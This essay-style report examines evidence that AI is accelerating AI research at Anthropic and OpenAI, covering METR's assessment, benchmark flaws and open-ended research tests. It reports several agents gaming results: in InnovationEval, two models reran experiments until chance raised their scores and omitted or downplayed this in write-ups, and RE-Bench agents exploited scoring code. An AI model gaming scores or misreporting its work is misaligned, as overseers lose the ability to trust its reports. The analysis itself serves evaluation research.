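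To measure acceleration, Anthropic split the history of its leading models at a chosen date, fitted a line to the scores on each side and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the split. Anthropic tried three split dates and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

The spread is wide because so few models determine the later slope. Suppose a company's best model gains 5 points every six months until one model gains 10. The ratio is 2 if the later line covers only the last two models, 1.5 if it covers three, and 1.3 if it covers four. Anthropic also tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. The line still bent upwards at Mythos Preview, but the size of the bend varied a great deal.

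Anthropic meant to use the index to rule out acceleration by AI, since AI cannot have sped up progress if progress has not sped up. That reasoning is mostly sound, though AI could hide a slowdown by doing the extra work that increasingly hard problems require. The test could not rule out acceleration by AI here because the index had risen faster than before, so Anthropic had to argue about the cause.

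### The argument that AI had not caused the rise

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace. The most direct was that people had made the advances behind Mythos Preview. Anthropic interviewed them, and they said they had no significant help from the weaker models available at the time. Their account is plausible, and they were in the best position to know. But Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish, so it describes this evidence as the hardest to substantiate publicly, although external reviewers saw more of it.

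Anthropic also pointed out that the index is backward-looking. A rise up to Mythos Preview reflects the work of people and earlier models, so even if AI had caused it, those earlier models would be responsible. This is correct, but it makes the interviews less useful, because the threshold is about what Mythos Preview could do for later research, and who built Mythos Preview has little bearing on that.

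The remaining reasons concern the model's own effect. In a survey, technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than they would be with no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. Anthropic argued that a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by much less than four times, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimated that the model less than doubled the pace of progress, and thought that doubling it in this way would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

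If the speed of progress grows roughly as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold gain in productivity doubles it, as those figures imply, the exponent is ln 2 ÷ ln 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then make progress 4^0.19, or about 1.3, times as fast. The result depends on how far a shortage of computing power holds research back, and AI might ease that shortage. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks a very large part of the acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. If AI helps to find those savings, 0.19 is too low.

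Finally, Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, since it investigated only the positive claims. The check would have missed any contribution that employees had not noticed.

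Only the productivity survey and the follow-up of early claims addressed Mythos Preview's effect on research, and both covered the first few weeks of its use. Anthropic had made an early version widely available to staff on 24 February and published its verdict on 7 April. It had decent grounds for thinking that AI had not yet doubled the pace, but weak grounds for thinking that Mythos Preview would not.

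### From "not yet" to about twice as fast

By August 2026, Anthropic's position had moved closer to the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covers the company's second Risk Report, which states that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's products. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

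The private version was less firm. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true speed-up above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

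METR was then in the middle of a much larger investigation. Its staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys and forecasts. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

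METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the passages that thezvi quotes, METR says it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Scores on the AECI alone had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The unreleased models affected this result. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. Outsiders who tested only public models could not see this part of the trend.

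Other reasonable analyses gave an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR offered two explanations for this gap: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In the first case, part of the apparent acceleration would come from a starting point that was set too low.

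### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, but said this judgement was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but METR warned, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that they are difficult to interpret.

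The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people had given them with little thought and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. The rule implied by Anthropic's April figures would convert a 12-fold productivity gain into about 1.6 times the progress, which is within METR's range.

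METR's central figures do not settle whether Anthropic crossed its threshold. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is twice the rate expected without significant AI contributions, so on this reading Anthropic fell slightly short. But the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects, and METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read the report and the policy together and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

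When a measurement has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, whether it meets a threshold of exactly 2 depends largely on how the assessor reads the wording. When Anthropic told financial regulators in November that it had met the threshold, it likewise relied on the models it expected and the overall pace of its research.

METR's findings support part of Anthropic's argument from April. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of how people built Mythos Preview. AI's share grew later. The weak point in April was the lag in benchmark scores. A company that waits for its models' effect on research to appear in those scores will learn of it only after using the models for months.

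### OpenAI's measures of its own research

OpenAI began publishing a different kind of evidence in September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its research organisation was logging 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of work by an agent) for every eight hours of human work. The number of experiments per researcher was also at its highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI also had more computing power by then, which could explain some of the increase.

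Such figures measure activity, which can grow without producing much. Anthropic similarly found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but it considers this almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain in productivity. A discussion of a personal model by Kwa, a METR researcher, shows how large the difference might be. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needed the same amount of that work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise means that engineers now do far less of that other work per line, or that many of the extra lines are worth less.

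Besides the rise from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, OpenAI estimates in its November report that its agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. Researchers chose these tasks because they needed them done, so nobody could have trained a model on the answers in advance. Agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

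The weakness is that the test, unlike a fixed suite, changes as people use it. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). Suppose agents succeed at 80% of monitoring jobs and 25% of difficult programming jobs. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the work to three-fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 58% with no change in ability. The rate can also fall with no change in ability if researchers hand over harder jobs as they come to trust the agents.

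The wording of one internal OpenAI poll is unusually close to that of the company's High threshold for self-improvement, which also refers to a mid-career research engineer. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The poll is more relevant to the threshold than a score on Kaggle competitions, but it records what a small group of employees prefer, not how much faster they work.

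The researchers still gave people most of the credit for ideas. They credited humans with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One of them credited Codex with key insights.

OpenAI has also published its models' log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text. It improved much faster in 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI credits this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. METR attributed much more of Anthropic's progress to AI. Both accounts can be right, since they concern different companies and log-perplexity covers only pretraining, but neither company has published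 enough for an outsider to work out how much automation contributed.

### Whether this evidence is more independent

The newer evidence is less exposed to the faults of the public suites, because a broken task in SWE-bench or RE-Bench would have had little effect on an employee interview or on OpenAI's record of delegated work. But this evidence also has common sources, and they are harder to see.

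METR and Anthropic both relied on the AECI, so a fault in Anthropic's internal benchmarks would have affected both of their estimates. OpenAI uses the same method. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives rates of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 for OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index and 14 points a year since late 2024 for Epoch AI's version. The three organisations use partly different scores, so they don't share every bad benchmark, but a weakness in the method would affect them all. METR warns that the AECI measures tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement, and the same could be true of the other versions.

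METR also depended on Anthropic for access. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Earlier in the year, METR had examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on that work could still state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

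Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. His reason for secrecy is serious, but it also means that the evidence is hardest to check when the acceleration matters most.

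Some details weaken the case for METR's independence. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed all this and added that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

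Other facts count in METR's favour. Its staff had not expected the substantial acceleration it found, according to thezvi, and it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the July models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's incentives are less clear. It was preparing to sell shares, and investors might welcome faster progress, but crossing the threshold would bring more scrutiny of its safety. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports but had not done so for the August report, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

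METR could correct Anthropic's reading of its data, as it did with the figure of 1.97, but it could not replace the data. Nobody outside the two organisations can correct the reading or replace the data. OpenAI's figures also come from inside the company, but it has published enough of them for critics to use. Naam built his case against the benchmark charts largely on OpenAI's numbers and used little from Anthropic, because Anthropic had not released data of the same detail and quality.

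## Open-ended research tests and what the shared suites leave out

OpenAI's internal records also show which parts of AI research its agents do. The company used a framework from Epoch AI to sort the agents' activity into six phases: choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. According to Help Net Security, researchers gave agents more work across these phases between January and August 2026, but the agents rarely did high-level planning. The six shared suites have a similar gap, because a model can do well on all of them without ever choosing what to study.

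### Where the six suites fall

Epoch AI worries that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, tries to list everything that AI research involves. It divides the work into six categories and more than 60 tasks, and rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. The ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI drew up the list from published work and brainstorming, so the paper is more useful for finding gaps than for measuring progress.

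The table below shows which of the six phases each of the six suites covers. "Main" means that the score depends mainly on work in that phase. "Some" means that agents must do some of that work, but for a goal the suite sets. A blank means that the tasks don't require it. These placements are judgements based on the suites' designs.

| Suite | Choosing directions | Designing approaches | Building code and data | Running experiments | Analysing results | Communicating |
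|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench and variants | | | main | | | |
| RE-Bench | | some | main | some | some | |
| HCAST | | | main | some | some | |
| MLE-bench | | some | main | some | some | |
| PaperBench | | | main | main | some | |
| Cybench | | | | | | |

Cybench's row is empty because Cybench tests hacking. The other five benchmarks focus on writing code, and none requires an agent to choose a research question or explain a finding to other researchers.

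Even the filled cells cover only part of their phase. MLE-bench gives an agent one GPU for a day, and RE-Bench's problems fit into eight hours. But Epoch AI's category for running experiments includes monitoring large training runs, rescuing them when something goes wrong, and keeping big clusters of machines working. The suites' code is also mostly public and fairly self-contained. Epoch AI's example of what METR's time-horizon tasks miss is someone coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. SWE-bench Pro's tasks from private startups come a little closer, as did OpenAI's Monorepo-Bench before the company dropped it.

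Agents also get little practice at abandoning a dead end. In most RE-Bench tasks, an agent can score its work whenever it likes, so it soon learns that an approach isn't working. A researcher may need weeks to find that out, and then has to decide whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small.

The suites concentrate on code partly because a program can grade it. Researchers have also paid the most attention to coding. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, an earlier Epoch AI study, participants named six kinds of research work, but every participant focused on software engineering when predicting what AI would automate.

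Choosing research directions is much harder to grade. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, in which a model must pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time, and random guessing would score 50%, which leaves a narrow range for distinguishing good judgement from mediocre judgement. The answers also record researchers' preferences, and the proposals they preferred may not be the ones that would have worked.

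### Two unpublished papers

In the summer of 2026, a team led by Princeton researchers tried to test the whole research cycle with what they call a shadow evaluation (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). They gave agents the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked that paper's authors to grade the agents' work as a conference submission. The agents could not look up or remember the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

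The team preferred this to sending AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two separate committees review the same submissions, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer could also submit many papers and report only the ones that got in.

One of the two questions was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was how to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should sound when a change in new data makes the model less accurate, but not when the change is harmless.

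Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each agent had $3,000 to run the model, separate credit for GPUs, and web access. The team extended the original five-day deadline to six days.

The agents repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and they needed a person's help with only one technical problem, a bug in OpenClaw. The literature reviews impressed both graders, who also thought the initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But they rejected both papers, scoring the one on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6.

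The agents gave up their best ideas too early. The agent studying personality traits planned to explore for 36 to 48 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches to the alarm, discarded them all within 14 hours, and argued that no such alarm could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried do not work. But he called the general conclusion "proof by example", because a few failures cannot show that every approach would fail.

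Both agents could ask an AI reviewer to assess their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again and had the money to do so. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235, and one agent declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline.

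The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. One member of the core team was a co-author of the human paper on the alarm, and some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Such bias could easily lower a paper's score by a point. But it is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the agents' own reviewer mostly recommended a weak rejection, and both papers broke the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

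The team's predictions also suggest that it was not simply looking for failure. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about technical trouble expected an agent to get stuck in errors it could not resolve, but this did not happen.

The lack of a human baseline is a bigger limitation. The original authors spent much longer than six days on their papers and used far more computing power, and nobody tested another researcher under the agents' deadline. The agents fell well short of a publishable paper, but a person with six days might have too.

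The team repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. Like Opus 4.8, it ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution, though it did find a more realistic dataset.

### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), gives agents a number to improve, so their scores do not depend on a reviewer's taste. According to a summary with the same title (Owen and Bye, 2026), each agent had to invent a technique for post-training, the further training that turns a basic language model into a useful one. Epoch AI compared the gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier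 mistakes. Neither model in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had been exposed to the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gains. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of them, apparently by copying older methods, but its technique slowed training considerably. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

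GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 both made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Their records show that they knew this would be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A company using such agents would have to check every result and lose some of the time it hoped to save.

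While Epoch AI was finishing the study, developers released newer models that had probably met the SDPO paper in training. These models no longer had to invent anything, but they still did worse than the original. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but gave up after several discouraging experiments, much as Opus 4.8 had abandoned its hypotheses in the shadow evaluations. A shortage of ideas was therefore not the only difficulty.

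Fable 5's result on InnovationEval may understate what the model could do without restrictions. Kirgis and colleagues did not use Fable 5 for their agents because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and Epoch AI may have tested the same restricted version. InnovationEval has covered only one discovery so far, and Epoch AI plans to repeat the method with others.

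### Choosing experiments in TasteVal

A third test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), gave a much more favourable result. The paper defines "research taste" as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal supplies the problem, so it tests only the last two skills. Jaffe and Sherburn had both helped to make two of the older suites, MLE-bench and PaperBench, but TasteVal shares no tasks with them.

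The model being tested acts as a researcher but cannot write code. It describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The eight private tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt may use 40 hours on one H100, a powerful graphics chip, and last up to 120 hours in total.

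Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and gave them the same budgets and coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The baseline for each task is therefore the best result from about three people, not all 24.

The main measure compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

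Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long the model and the expert took to reach the lower of their two final scores. If an expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, equivalent to reaching the expert's final score in about 17 hours. The 95% interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over the experts could be small. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of salary.

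A small difference in quality can produce a large multiplier. Suppose an expert's score rises from 0.9 after 20 hours to 1.0 after 40, and a model's score is 11% higher at every point. The model reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2, although its final result is only 11% better. The choice of measure also affects the trend. The best models' compute multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since. Their final scores relative to the experts' doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration.

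The experts were still better at judging whether a result was more than chance. The strongest ones began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to classify 540 of the models' submissions by novelty, and none contained a component that was new to the published literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. Most combined known methods, and 8% modified one. TasteVal's tasks evidently do not require much invention, so they cannot show whether people are better at it than models.

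### Why the results point different ways

Opus 5.5 succeeded partly because it is newer than any model in the shadow evaluations. That does not explain the whole contrast, because Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8, whose two papers the graders rejected. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.84 (interval 0.45 to 1.78), so it was roughly as efficient as the best experts. The same model could choose experiments well for a problem with a clear score and still fail badly at open-ended research.

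The separate coding agent also seems to have made little difference. When Opus 4.8 both designed the experiments and wrote the code, its multiplier was 0.80. The comparison was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

The clarity of the goal probably matters more. In TasteVal, the model gets a score after each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method and the data used for these interim scores. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell by more than half, from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the models because the experts had worked with the scores visible. The agents in the shadow evaluations had a harder job, since they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

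InnovationEval's agents failed despite having a clear score, but the standard they had to meet was much higher. At $119 an hour, the salary Jaffe and Sherburn used, an average TasteVal expert can have worked at most about 77 hours on a task. SDPO was good enough to publish, and most researchers trying to beat the same baseline would probably not have found anything as good. InnovationEval's agents also had 75 times as much computing to manage. Together, the three tests suggest that agents can match a week or two of expert work towards a measurable goal, but cannot yet reliably produce a publishable discovery.

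Having a score to beat may also have encouraged dishonesty. In the shadow evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol stated its hypotheses in advance and reported that they had failed. In InnovationEval, the same model reran its experiments to get lucky results and didn't mention the reruns in its write-up. This compares single projects, but it fits what evaluators have seen on RE-Bench and Anthropic's internal tasks. TasteVal shows that careful design can limit the problem, since its checks found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions.

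### From untested to unable

An empty column in the table means that none of the suites test that ability, but models may still have it. OpenAI's records of how its staff use agents don't show what agents are able to do either. Researchers may keep the planning for themselves because agents do it badly, or because they enjoy it. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the researchers think they are still better than agents at picking promising directions, though one of them doubted that this would last long.

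Abilities that common benchmarks don't test may also improve along with the ones they do. None of the six suites measures the choice of experiments separately, yet models' compute multipliers in TasteVal closely followed their scores on the ordinary benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Before December 2025, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index, and afterwards with every 4.6 points. Someone looking only at the index would have had a good idea of which models were better at choosing experiments, but would have badly underestimated how fast this ability was improving.

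Other parts of research taste have improved more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend they would not close 90% of it until late 2030. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, 2026) found that models' ideas were reasonable but covered a narrower range than people's. OpenAI's agents succeed far more often at some kinds of research work than at others. A model's skill at one part of research therefore does not reliably predict its skill at the rest.

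This uncertainty did little harm while models were failing the shared suites, because those failures were enough to rule out full automation. Once models pass, a developer can rule it out only with evidence that the models lack some other ability.

The shadow evaluations provide evidence of this kind, but very little. Two failures in two attempts are statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 78%, though the very low scores make such a high rate implausible for Opus 4.8 on papers like these. The scores are much weaker evidence about Opus 5.5, or about research questions with quicker feedback.

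### Whether engineering gains are enough

A model that cannot do open-ended research might still greatly speed up AI progress by automating engineering. *TastyBench*, a post about another test of research taste, gives concern about this acceleration as a reason people have studied taste less than engineering.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agree that agents can bring faster progress on narrow problems such as efficiency, but do not expect this to lead to explosive progress. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up only part of a job:

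overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here *f* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI makes 60% of research work ten times as fast, the whole job goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if that 60% became faster still, the whole job could never go more than 2.5 times as fast.

The missing abilities matter more for some safety thresholds than for others. By the same formula, an agent that never chose a research question could, in this example, more than double the speed of research. That might meet the acceleration part of Anthropic's threshold, if a shortage of computing power did not hold progress back. It would not meet the part about replacing all of the company's research staff, or OpenAI's Critical level. A developer could therefore cite the shadow evaluations as evidence against full automation, but not against a dramatic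 acceleration.

Evidence from inside the companies suggests imperfect agents are already valuable. OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6), but the figure is only a rough guide because it reflects opinions about a hypothetical trade. Yet eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

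In the same autumn as InnovationEval's poor results, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, AI can double a leading developer's pace while still failing to rediscover a single training method.

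How much further the pace could rise depends on when models acquire the abilities they still lack. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The estimated chance that improving research taste would by itself set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that taste improves as fast in real research as on eight small tasks with clear scores. The extrapolation also leaves out the first of the six phases, choosing a problem, because TasteVal always supplies one.

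## What the cases have in common and how much agreement proves

A gap like TasteVal's differs from most faults in these tests because the conclusion can be wrong even when every score is accurate. The table compares it with the other main errors. "Exposed" lists the assessors whose results the error could have affected, whether or not it changed a verdict.

| Test | Source of error | Effect on scores | Exposed | How it came to light |
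|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Unit tests that reject correct fixes | too low | everyone who ran it | Engineers reviewed the tasks that o3 kept failing |
| SWE-bench Verified | Answers in the training data | too high | everyone who ran it | OpenAI got three companies' models to recite fixes |
| SWE-bench Pro | Broken tasks, some too strict and some too lenient | both | everyone who ran it | Datacurve and OpenAI audited the public tasks |
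| RE-Bench | Scoring code that agents can exploit | too high | METR, Google DeepMind, Amazon | METR examined o3's attempts |
| RE-Bench | A scaffold designed for 2024 models | possibly too low | Google DeepMind, for several models | Inferred from the test's design |
| METR's time horizon | A penalty in the curve-fitting program | too high for strong models | everyone who cited the figures | METR corrected its program |
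| MLE-bench | Scaffolds that let agents stop early | too low | anyone using such a scaffold | OpenAI compared three scaffolds |
| PaperBench | Mistakes by the AI judge | probably too low for good work, too high for poor work | anyone using that judge | OpenAI graded some attempts by hand |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Problems no model could solve under the test conditions | too low | OpenAI, for several models | OpenAI reviewed the problems |
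| Cybench | Answers that agents looked up online | slightly too high | CAISI and others who allowed internet access | CAISI searched its transcripts |
| All six suites | No tasks in choosing what to study | none, but conclusions may be too broad | everyone who relied on them | Comparison with a list of research work |

People found all of these errors by inspecting the tasks, graders, software or transcripts, not by noticing that two assessors got different scores. This is to be expected, because shared errors move everyone's scores the same way and so look like agreement. Disagreement is more useful when the tasks differ, as in the American and British institutes' hacking tests of o1.

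Inspecting a suite's tasks takes a lot of work. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned version of SWE-bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking problems that an automated audit had flagged. The team repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89. Together these make up 66% of the public tasks, more than twice the share that OpenAI had estimated was broken, although some repairs may only have made a sound task harder to cheat on.

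The evidence of contamination is also stronger now. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which leading models reproduced SWE-bench's fixes far more often than similar code from outside the benchmark. Chance matches on short fixes would not explain that difference.

### False alarms and false reassurance

Suppose a developer will investigate further if a model scores at least 50% on a suite. One model can do 60% of the work the suite is meant to test, but 30% of the tasks are broken and nobody can pass them. If the broken tasks are a random selection, the model scores 42%, and the developer is falsely reassured that it lacks the ability. Another model can do 45% of the work and has memorised the answers to a further 10% of the tasks. If no tasks are broken, it scores 55%, and this false alarm leads the developer to do extra testing or add an unnecessary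 safeguard.

Missing tasks can also cause false reassurance. A developer may take a low score as proof that a model cannot speed up research, even though the model is good at something the suite doesn't test.

Zhu and colleagues found that flaws in agentic benchmarks can make scores too high or too low by up to 100% in relative terms. In SWE-Lancer, one of the tests OpenAI used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an agent could score 100% without completing a single task. This flaw would make a public ranking unreliable, but a low score could still be good evidence that a model lacks the ability, as long as the tasks are sound. According to Zhu and colleagues' checklist, if agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if agents pass only the hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

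Inflated scores can falsely reassure a developer who is comparing models. If an older model, already judged safe, scored 70% with the help of leaked answers and a newer one scores 65% without them, the newer model looks weaker even though it may be more capable. Inflated scores for older models can also hide an acceleration in progress, and scores that were too low can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't.

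Inflated scores also make real warnings easier to dismiss. METR had good reason to distrust the longest time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which counted cheating as success, but a dangerously capable model that also cheated could produce the same estimate.

### How much five agreeing assessments are worth

Averaging several estimates reduces the errors that differ between them but not an error they all share. To put a number on this, suppose that *n* assessors estimate the same quantity, such as one model's ability, and that their errors are equally large on average. Let *r* be the correlation between any two assessors' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. If the variance of each assessor's error is *s*², the variance of the error in their average is:

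variance of the average = (s² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With unrelated errors, the variance would be *s*² ÷ *n*. The correlated assessments are therefore worth as much as this smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of five assessments | Limit, however many assessors join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2 |
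| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

These correlations are illustrative. Estimating the real ones would require many organisations to test the same models, and they seldom do.

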